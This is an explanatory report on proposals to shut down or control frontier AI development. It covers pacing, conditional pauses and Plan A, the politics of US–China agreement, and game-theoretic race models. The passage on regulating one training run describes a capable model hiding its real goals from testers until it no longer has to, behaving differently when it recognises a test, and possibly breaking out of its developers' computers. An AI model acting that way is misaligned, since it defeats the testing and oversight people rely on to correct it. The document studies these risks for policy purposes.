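# The political conditions for shutting down frontier AI or controlling its takeoff worldwide

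## What are a shutdown and a controlled takeoff, and what would make either viable?

A shutdown is an enforced international halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. In a controlled takeoff, development continues more slowly under international supervision, and each step forward must first pass a safety test. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI have proposed many versions of both, but no government has yet agreed to either.

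Both proposals concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies train these models by passing large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers until the network performs well. Running a finished model, for example to answer questions or write software, is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which is measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A government could ban the training of stronger models and still let everyone run existing ones. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that engineers grow these systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so their inner workings are opaque even to their builders.

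Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, a much broader meaning than the one in these proposals.) A takeoff could be fast because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer.

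Both proposals stem from a fear of loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Alignment research tries to make systems do what people intend, but even success might not be enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November 2026 that an AI designed to follow human intentions could still be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

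### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made the first widely known demand for a halt. In an open letter, it asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of scientists, business people and public figures signed the letter, but no halt followed.

The letter's exact terms had few defenders even among its signatories. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause might change nothing. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and the companies could then make one large jump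 instead of several small ones. The companies most likely to obey were also the ones that cared most about safety, and they would lose ground to the rest.

Amodei has a different complaint, that nobody could have used the time well in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the deception and cheating that safety researchers now need to study. He thinks an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the danger, but in a second essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported in December 2026.

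### Proposals from weakest to strongest

"Pause" and "slow down" cover very different demands. It helps to ask what each demand forbids, what it allows, and who decides.

| Proposal | Forbidden | Still allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary caution | Nothing by law; a company holds back where its own policy tells it to | Everything else | Each company |
| Pacing | Raising capabilities faster than a set rate, or without matching safeguards | Slower training; running and selling models | A national regulator, or companies acting together |
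| Conditional pause | Passing a stated capability limit before a stated condition holds | All work below the limit | Whoever judges that the condition holds |
| Controlled takeoff | Frontier development outside international supervision | Slow, supervised development; running existing models | The participating governments, above all the United States and China |
| Shutdown | All frontier development, and perhaps research into better training methods | Probably running existing models; smaller systems | The governments jointly, or an international body |

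Some AI companies already take voluntary precautions. Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect wrote in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* in September 2026 that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra care. But each company picks its own threshold, and Miailhe says companies move them for fear of losing their edge. Two companies have gone further, though either could change its mind at any time. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei presents the delay as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

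Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked for help with this in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, then worked out what pacing might require in the US. One option would make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The most ambitious option would cap the risk itself, for instance at a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. The proposal concedes that this cap is enormously high by the standards of aviation, and that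 companies might still struggle to stay under it.

A rule that slows AI development can become a pause if it is tightened. For example, raising the share of compute reserved for customers from 70% to 100% would leave a company none for training. Amodei proposes a milder form of pacing, in which a much more capable new model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

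A conditional pause ends when a specified goal is met, whereas the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended after a set time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a conditional pause in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed a similar plan for the whole industry. Their text doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), so nobody can yet fill in the last column of the table for the best-known conditional pause proposal.

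The two strongest proposals, a shutdown and a controlled takeoff, both begin with countries gathering their AI chips into places that inspectors can easily monitor. *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* (Arnold, 2025) describes how they then differ. Under a shutdown, nobody may use those chips for frontier development. People might still run existing models that seem safe, and an international organisation might have to approve any research into new algorithms. Under a controlled takeoff, frontier research continues slowly and carefully, and AI systems do much of the alignment research.

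Proposals for international supervision have come from the AI industry as well as its critics. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. The fullest recent plan for a controlled takeoff is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its main scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe it as roughly a decade of slower development in the open.

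*AI 2040* also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, a halt that its supporters hope would last more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors has written that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by other people, presents a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades.

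Some politicians want to ban only superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw it permanently. This ban would be narrower than a shutdown in one respect, because companies could keep building stronger models until they reached the forbidden level. Someone would have to define that level and recognise it before a company passed it. A national law would also leave every other country free to continue.

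### Who would have to agree

The distribution of AI compute is a fair guide to whose agreement matters. In an October 2026 update in *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. World capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so older chips add little to the total and these figures are close to shares of all installed compute. Miailhe's article gives an older split, still in circulation, of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. By either estimate, the United States and China together host more than four fifths of the world's AI compute.

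The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a chip's location does not establish who uses it, because companies rent computing power across borders. According to the November 2026 estimate in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, such remote access provides about a fifth of the compute available to China, and a third of the compute fit to train the most advanced models. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures on AI computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. An American negotiator could therefore be confident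 of the US lead but badly wrong about how much compute China would have to declare.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A shutdown would therefore directly stop the work of only a minority of the world's AI chips. Inspectors would also have to watch many of the others, because a data centre that serves customers today could train a model next month.

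Countries that make AI chips, or the machines needed to produce them, also have influence out of proportion to their own AI industries. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Miotti argues that a supply chain this narrow makes a ban practicable. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, goes further and argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, would stop frontier development because everyone else is far behind. That would hold only until somebody caught up. The AI Futures Project claims more modestly that an American slowdown would also slow China, because the American models available for Chinese companies to copy or steal would be less capable.

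### Three tests

People who argue about whether a halt is "possible" often misunderstand each other because they have different obstacles in mind. One person may mean that the US and China will never sign an agreement, while another means that they will sign one and cheat. A proposal is viable only if it passes three separate tests.

Adoption requires the governments that matter to agree to binding terms. Enforcement requires catching cheaters, or deterring them with the prospect of being caught and punished. Durability requires the arrangement to last as long as it is needed, which varies greatly between proposals. Plan A has to hold until 2040. The draft treaty might have to hold for several decades, and a conditional pause might have to hold until a milestone that nobody can date in advance.

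A proposal can easily pass one test and fail another. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which contained common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but no binding limits on the chemicals destroying the ozone. It passed the test of adoption but contained nothing to enforce. Binding limits came two years later, with the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement could likewise attract signatures by asking for very little.

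Durability is the hardest of the three to judge in advance, because several things could end a halt. Training methods become more efficient and chips improve, so a dangerous model may eventually need only ordinary computers. *Pause For Thought* estimates that a total stop would struggle to last more than a few years, though it concedes that one might gain a few decades. Politics could end a halt sooner. One reader who replied to Arnold pointed to elections, the deaths of leaders and shifts of power between countries, and added that if a shutdown lapsed, a quick takeoff could follow that was about as dangerous as the one it had postponed.

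## Which is easier to win, a shutdown or a controlled takeoff?

In a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Raymond Arnold doubts that a controlled takeoff is any easier to win than a shutdown. A controlled takeoff sounds easier because it asks for less. Companies keep some of their research, governments keep the hope of new medicines, and nobody has to give up on superintelligence for a generation. Arnold had heard supporters of a controlled takeoff say flatly that a shutdown will never happen, as though their own plan were much more realistic. Arnold prefers a shutdown but thinks a controlled takeoff would still be much better than the present course.

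### Arnold's argument

Both plans begin by gathering AI chips where inspectors can watch them, which is expensive and lets rivals see some of each other's most valuable equipment. Arnold expects world leaders to do this only once they take the dangers of AI much more seriously than they do now. By then, they would also find other costly measures, including a halt, more reasonable.

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that governments ever gather and monitor the chips, which both plans require. If they did, they would have an 80% chance of agreeing on a controlled takeoff and a 50% chance of agreeing on a shutdown. The overall chances would then be 8% and 5%. Someone who calls a controlled takeoff realistic and a shutdown impossible has to believe that governments would take the enormous step of gathering and monitoring the chips and then almost certainly refuse to agree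 on a shutdown.

One reader rejected Arnold's premise, arguing that if the only remaining projects were one American and one Chinese, both public, inspectors might monitor how they used their chips without anyone having to move any. That would make the first step of a controlled takeoff easier. Arnold answered that possible arrangements range from all countries pooling their chips to single companies being a bit careful, and that the essay compares only the global versions. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a controlled takeoff, is a global version that includes joint control of the chip supply and audits of every data centre, so Arnold's premise roughly holds for it.

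Arnold also argues that people should compare a shutdown with a controlled takeoff that works. A weak one, in which a new agency approves nearly everything, might be easy to win but would do little good. A working one needs officials who can tell a safe training run from an unsafe one, and an agency that can resist being steered by the companies it regulates. Arnold fears a class of officials who know nothing about AI and hand out permits as favours. A shutdown could have the same problems, for instance if officials had to decide which research into algorithms to allow, but the ban on large training runs would limit the damage.

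Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on Plan A and thinks a flawed version is worth more than that. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Greenblatt's opinion that the plan would survive partial or clumsy implementation fairly well. Greenblatt thinks checks on compute and very open research would achieve a lot by themselves, and that a poor version could grow into a better one. Arnold partly agrees, because a captured bureaucracy would at least be slow, and someone who only wants to buy time could reasonably settle for one.

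A halt is also simpler. Arnold thinks countries could coordinate more easily around "everyone stops" than around "everyone slows down and does their best with current techniques". Game theorists would call the first a Schelling point, an option people converge on because it stands out. A Schelling point helps people who already want an agreement settle on its terms, but it does much less to make them want one. Supporters of a conditional pause accept that a flat ban is easier to explain, but they expect their own proposal to win more support. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and a rule against building one in future doesn't require anyone to give up what they are doing today.

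Arnold's remaining points favor both plans over a race. When a company needs to ship its next product, its researchers are under pressure to decide that the product is safe. Either plan could remove that pressure if a trusted third party controlled the compute and made the safety decision. Frightening demonstrations of AI may also change what politicians will accept, so Arnold wants campaigners to argue for treaties now and have proposals ready when that happens.

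### One training run under two rules

To see how much simpler a ban is in practice, suppose a company asks to train a model on 20,000 advanced chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run would use 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million, or roughly 4 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose first that the law bans every run above 10^24 operations. The regulator has to know how many chips the company will use, how fast they are and how long they will run. Rough figures are enough, because the run would still be ten times over the limit if the chips achieved only 10% of their top speed instead of 40%. The regulator can refuse without knowing what the model would be able to do or why the company wants it. But it has to check that nobody is splitting a banned run into smaller pieces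 at several sites, or passing off training as service to customers. Someone also has to lower the limit from time to time, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

If the law allows any training run that is "safe enough", the regulator must predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break out of the company's computers, or speed up research on its own successor. Trends from earlier models help, but they may not hold when a company changes its methods.

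The regulator also needs to know whether the model will have the goals its developers intend. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, explained that tests may not reveal this because a capable model that understands its situation could hide its real goals until it no longer has to. Even if the model is honest, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure to be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 serious situations. If the model can tell a test from real use, those results are very weak evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

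If the model's goals might be bad, the regulator must judge whether the company's safeguards would contain it anyway. It must also decide how much risk to accept. The company may put the chance of disaster at 0.5% and a critic at 10%, and there may be no experiment to settle the matter before the run starts. Finally, the American regulator needs some idea of whether its Chinese counterpart would approve the same application, because if it would, an American refusal might only give China the lead.

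Approval in stages would make this easier. The regulator could allow a tenth of the training run, test the unfinished model and decide about the rest, which would replace some of the predictions with measurements. But many cases would be less clear. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company that publishes a training dataset meant only to make its AI smoother to use. India's regulator, known for being lenient, allows it. Academics begin to feel that the model has become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it. They write to the American regulator, which is already dealing with complaints about a biased European model and a data centre that harms fish.

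A ban avoids these judgements only while it lasts. If people intend to build superintelligence eventually, someone will have to approve a run, and the regulator will then face all the questions that the "safe enough" standard raises. In a later exchange about the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates a halt, a supporter of Plan A argued that the world would be back in something like Plan A once the treaty's governing body began to approve development. A defender of the treaty replied that this is no reason to write the approval rules now, because the people who make the decision will know more. That seems fair, but it means that although a halt's simplicity makes it easier to adopt and police, it doesn't make the halt easier to end.

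### Would leaders gamble or cheat?

One reader's objection to Arnold's essay concerns the age of politicians. Most people with real power are over 50. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a long halt would probably mean that they die of natural causes, while gambling on it might let them live far longer. The reader cited a relatively optimistic expert who puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at around 20%, and fears that many leaders would privately take those odds.

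Others in the discussion found this unconvincing. Governments are nowhere near making such a calculation, though some people in AI companies may be. Most people would refuse even a 5% risk of destroying the world, and leaders have children and grandchildren too. Many people also dismiss radical life extension as science fiction. The first reader had a good answer to this last point, which was that a leader who accepts that superintelligence could kill everyone already believes it would be immensely powerful, and should find it easy to believe that it could cure diseases.

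The discussion contained no evidence about how leaders would choose. But if the objection has any force, it is stronger against a shutdown than against a controlled takeoff. In Plan A, a leader who is 65 in 2030 would be 75 when superintelligence arrives. In Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a shutdown, the halt would ideally last more than 25 years, so the same leader would be at least 90. Plan A also lets AI reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, so some of the medical benefits could come before superintelligence.

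The same reader expected governments to continue AI research in secret, or even openly, after a treaty banned private research. Arnold asked why this should count against a shutdown more than against a controlled takeoff. Both plans depend on countries declaring and monitoring their chips, so a government that cheats on one could cheat on the other. The reader then said the most likely outcome was a few open government projects, ideally with American and Chinese teams that shared their results. That is a controlled takeoff, so the reader was predicting that governments would prefer this to a shutdown.

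Arnold is right about the opportunity to cheat, but the reward for cheating may be greater under a halt. One of Plan A's authors imagines a secret project with 100,000 chips. It would gain little under Plan A, because the legal projects would have far more compute and keep improving, but under a halt it would have no competition. By 2040 its researchers might have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart AI development safely. A government that fears such a project in a rival country will be more reluctant to sign a halt.

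One weakness particular to Plan A is that it requires companies to publish their research, so cheats could read everything the honest projects discovered. One reader of *AI 2040* could not see why a secret Chinese project in the scenario, with access to that research, needs more than ten years to do what the open race would have done in about one. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks a project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That may be true while the open projects are advancing, but Plan A also pauses them for several years when their AI reaches the level of top human experts.

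### Greenblatt's plans A to D

Arnold compares two plans for a world that is ready to act, while Greenblatt asked in 2025 what to do in worlds with different amounts of political will, and labelled the answers Plans A to D. *AI 2040* restated these plans in July 2026, and thezvi summarises that version. Plan A is a deal with China to slow down. In Plan B, the United States fights China and sabotages other countries' projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer "burns the lead", meaning it uses its head start to work on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and thezvi thinks the world is still mostly in Plan D.

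Each plan requires fewer people to change their minds than the one before. Plan A requires two rival governments to agree, Plan B requires the consent of only one government, and Plan C may require only the consent of the leading company. Plan D doesn't require anyone to act differently. Someone who wants Plan A can therefore also prepare for Plan C, in case the political will for Plan A never develops.

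A shutdown needs at least as much political will as Plan A. The AI Futures Project was sympathetic to Plan S but did not recommend it, because an agreement between countries would be hard to reach and unstable. But a supporter of Plan A, in the later exchange about MIRI's treaty, was less sure that a shutdown would be harder to sell. Plan A automates much of the economy before superintelligence arrives. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and the population lives largely on a payment from the state. People who dislike technology would probably prefer a halt. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by thezvi, also could not see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, as happens in the scenario in 2030.

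A defender of the shutdown argued in the same exchange that the two campaigns would be nearly identical for years, because nobody expects to jump straight to either plan. Both sides would start with whatever national rules and easy agreements they could get, then build on them. By the time governments had carried out all of Plan A, a shutdown might be only two or three steps further. This repeats Arnold's point about the shared first step, and it is hard to dispute for the early years. It is weaker for the later ones, because Plan A leaves many companies, workers and pensioners dependent on income from advanced AI, and they would have reasons to resist the last steps to a shutdown.

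Low expectations can also make a shutdown harder to win. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI described meeting a former MIRI researcher while handing out leaflets. The researcher was very worried about extinction but would not sign a petition for a shutdown, because they thought a shutdown wasn't feasible. If enough people who want a shutdown refuse to say so until it becomes realistic, politicians will conclude that hardly anyone wants it. Several people in the discussion therefore asked supporters of other plans to say publicly that they would prefer a shutdown if they thought one was possible.

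Plan A doesn't predict an easy win either. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it puts the chance of its proposal or something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. On those figures, the chance of getting Plan A and avoiding catastrophe is about 4–17%.

The same arithmetic shows how much easier Plan A must be to win for it to be the better goal. Suppose that a shutdown, once adopted, would avert catastrophe 95% of the time. With Kokotajlo's figure of 85% for Plan A, the shutdown is the better goal only if it is at least nine tenths as likely to be adopted as Plan A. Someone who gives Plan A just a 30% chance of ending well should prefer the shutdown even if it is only a third as likely to be adopted. This leaves out the possibility that a campaign for one plan produces the other. People who agree on each plan's chance of adoption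 can therefore still disagree about which to campaign for.

### The disagreements behind the choice

Much of the gap between 85% and 30% comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. Plan A relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks that a billion AI researchers, each working at a hundred times human speed, might do it in a few years if they were trustworthy. Nate Soares of MIRI, as thezvi reports, expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. The honest answer may be that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, and he doubts that people would listen to it.

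Soares still doesn't think trying Plan A would be completely fatal. With luck and unusual competence, its research might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to a shutdown. Plan A allows for this, since the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The supporter of Plan A in the treaty exchange was also pessimistic about current methods, but thought that having extra years or decades, rather than no extra time, would greatly improve the odds. On this view, only someone nearly certain that AI-assisted research will fail should reject Plan A.

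People also disagree about how to use the extra decades a shutdown would provide. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader wanted to use them to make people more intelligent, so that wiser researchers could work on alignment later. An author replied that it was almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence within 30 years, and unlikely even in 60. If that is right, a shutdown would have to last many decades for this approach to work, which makes it harder to persuade governments that want an end date.

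Some people fear a Chinese-led superintelligence as much as a misaligned one, and they have reason to dislike both plans. MIRI's treaty would give up America's technological lead, as its drafters admit, and Plan A deliberately lets other countries catch up. Someone who thinks Chinese control would be nearly as bad as extinction will probably prefer Plan B, or a race. Someone who is more afraid of misalignment can accept concessions to China, as the Plan A supporter in the treaty exchange did. How people weigh these two fears therefore mostly determines whether they want an agreement at all, and has less effect on which agreement they choose.

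The last big disagreement is about how stable a long halt would be, which mattered most to the same Plan A supporter. When people on that side of the debate played out such agreements in war games, the agreements often broke down, which could bring on the fast takeoff that a halt had only postponed. A defender of the shutdown replied that governments able to choose a slow takeoff now could also choose one after a halt. That is true only if they end the halt deliberately, before it collapses.

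A broken Plan A could be worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal would hold back software from about 2030 while the world went on building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about 10,000-fold by 2040. If the deal then failed, AI systems could improve themselves with far more compute than they would have had in 2030.

Plan A addresses this by requiring that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if it broke down, and by making each side able to destroy the other's. That would return the world roughly to where it was before the deal. But governments would have to carry out the destruction, or credibly threaten it, just when they trusted each other least. Some readers of *AI 2040* would prefer a halt that begins by scrapping many of the chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, so that nobody could race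 for years if it collapsed. A Plan A co-author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, and that governments willing to do one might well be willing to do the other.

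## When would the United States, China and other countries agree to stop?

A government may prefer a worldwide halt to a race and still race because it fears stopping alone. Game theory has two standard models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would rather have stopped. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other does, and they race only because they don't trust each other. Reassurance can be enough to solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs some penalty for cheating.

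### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two equally strong countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or stop. Winning the race is worth 100 to a country, and falling behind is worth 0. If both stop, each gets 50. If either country races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to each. If both race and no catastrophe happens, each is equally likely to win.

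A country that races while the other stops gets 100 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so its average is 100 − 200p. If both race, each gets 50 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so each averages 50 − 150p.

| What the two countries do | Average result for country A | If p is 10% | If p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B stops | 100 − 200p | 80 | 40 |
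| A stops, B races | −100p | −10 | −30 |
| Both race | 50 − 150p | 35 | 5 |

When p is 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B stops (80 against 50) or races (35 against −10). The same is true for B, so both race and get 35, although each would get 50 if both stopped. When p is 30%, it becomes an assurance game, because A now does better by stopping if B stops (50 against 40) but still does better by racing if B races. The change happens at p = 25%, where the payoff from racing while the other side stops, 100 − 200p, equals the 50 each side gets if both stop.

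Even when the risk is above 25%, each government still has to believe that the other will stop. At a risk of 30%, stopping makes sense for a government only if it is at least 78% sure that the other will stop too. At 40%, it needs to be only 50% sure.

The 25% figure depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. Many people think human extinction would be far worse than winning would be good. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, racing against a country that has stopped is a mistake once the risk passes about 4.5%. Two leaders who accept the same risk estimate could therefore have different incentives to race.

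Below the threshold, an agreement needs a way to catch cheating (the next section discusses how inspectors might do this). Suppose inspectors catch a secret project with probability d, and the other country then races too. If no catastrophe happens, a country that cheats gets 100 if it isn't caught and an average of 50 if it is, or 100 − 50d on average. After allowing for catastrophe, cheating is worth (1 − p)(100 − 50d) − 100p. Keeping the agreement is worth 50, so it is the better choice when d is greater than (1 − 4p)/(1 − p).

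In this example, inspectors would have to catch two thirds of secret projects if governments saw a 10% risk, but only a quarter if they saw a 20% risk. Fear and verification can therefore partly replace each other. A government that saw no risk would cheat if it had any chance of escaping notice, so verification would have to be perfect to deter it.

Inspections must be good enough to deter whichever government is less worried about the risk. Suppose one government, say Beijing, puts the risk at 10% and the other, Washington, puts it at 20%. Inspections that catch a quarter of secret projects would deter Washington from cheating, but they would have to catch two thirds to deter Beijing. Convincing Beijing that the risk is 15% would lower the two-thirds requirement to 47%, while convincing Washington that it is 30% would not lower it.

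Rivals are rarely equal, and a lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one country would win an open race four times out of five. Being caught cheating on an agreement would do that country little harm, because the punishment is a race it expects to win.

| Risk of catastrophe | Detection needed for equal rivals | For a leader with an 80% chance of winning | For a follower with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
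| 5% | 84% | No rate is enough | 53% |
| 10% | 67% | No rate is enough | 42% |
| 15% | 47% | No rate is enough | 29% |
| 20% | 25% | 63% | 16% |

Until the risk reaches about 17%, the leader would rather both countries race than both stop, so even perfect inspections would not persuade it to stop. A halt that preserved its lead might. If such a halt were worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the follower, the leader would want to stop alongside its rival once the risk passed 15%, but the follower would not agree until the risk reached 35%. The leader could close that gap by offering something else the follower wants, such as trade or access to chips.

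The example assumes that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for an even race, though a secret project might have built up a decisive lead by then. It also leaves out false alarms. At a risk of 10%, both countries would lose 15 points each time one set off a race. Other omissions make a halt look harder than it is. Two racers are probably more dangerous than one, because each is under pressure to skimp on safety. Governments also deal with each other for decades, so one that cheats on AI could suffer for it in trade or military talks. Finally, the example treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a president, a defence ministry and an AI company could each put different numbers in the table.

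### Published models of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this game. It fixes the risk from racing at 15% and varies how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, the leader's head start, the winner's share of the benefit, and how uncertain both sides are about what it takes to build superintelligence. At the same 15% risk, the simple example becomes an assurance game when a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

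The model has four kinds of result. If governments think a loss of control would do fairly little harm, both race, especially when they are almost level. If they think it would be extremely harmful, each stops whatever the other does. The simple example never produces this second result, because one racer in it is as dangerous as two. The third result, called Trust, is an assurance game that occurs between these extremes. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader is frightened and well ahead, so it stops, and the follower takes the opportunity to overtake it. Subversion is a problem for anyone who hopes that China would follow the example of an American halt.

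A halt is easier to sustain when the winner of the AI race would gain a smaller advantage over the loser, and when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. The second condition is becoming harder to meet, because every advance in AI makes superintelligence look more achievable.

Roussel and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because open letters and opinion polls suggest that people are taking a loss of control more seriously. But the model depends on how much the few people who would make the decision fear that loss, and polls are weak evidence of this. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

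Earlier models differ on which game the world is in. As Roussel and colleagues summarise them, Armstrong and colleagues described a race to the bottom, in which competitors skimp on safety. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argued that the world is already in an assurance game, because a race also makes war between great powers more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Much of this disagreement is about the payoffs, which nobody can measure in advance.

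Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know too much about each other's progress. This makes inspection harder, because inspectors have to show each government that the other has stopped, preferably without revealing how far ahead or behind it was.

Most of these models describe a single decision. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how incentives change during a pause. A country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. As it catches up, there are fewer ideas left to pick up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, which should reassure the United States. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the leader's paused level sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. Gan finds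 that cooperation can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In one worked example, this condition holds for the first 18.9 months. The exact figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it is hard to avoid cooperation becoming more difficult over time unless the agreement also limits chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project. Since every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War. The sabotage could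 begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they suggested that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres far from cities.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a country that discovers a secret project destroys it before it can do any harm, leaving the cheat with a payoff of 0. At a risk of 10%, the agreement then holds if inspectors catch at least 38% of secret projects, compared with 67% when the only punishment is a race. The threat of sabotage could also restrain a confident leader that doesn't fear a race, because its lead is worth nothing if its project is destroyed.

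Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or believable enough. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not better training methods. A government might know where every large data centre is without knowing whether the models inside are two months or ten years from superintelligence, so it could attack too late or for no reason. There is also no obvious line that a project must not cross, and if AI systems speed up their own development, a project might cross any line before its rivals decide how to respond.

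Sabotage may not work for long, either. A company can keep copies of its models in several places and spread training across many sites, so a cyberattack might delay it by only a few weeks. A missile strike would do more damage, but bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power. If Washington doubts that Beijing would launch such a strike, the threat won't deter it, and if Washington is wrong, the result could be nuclear war.

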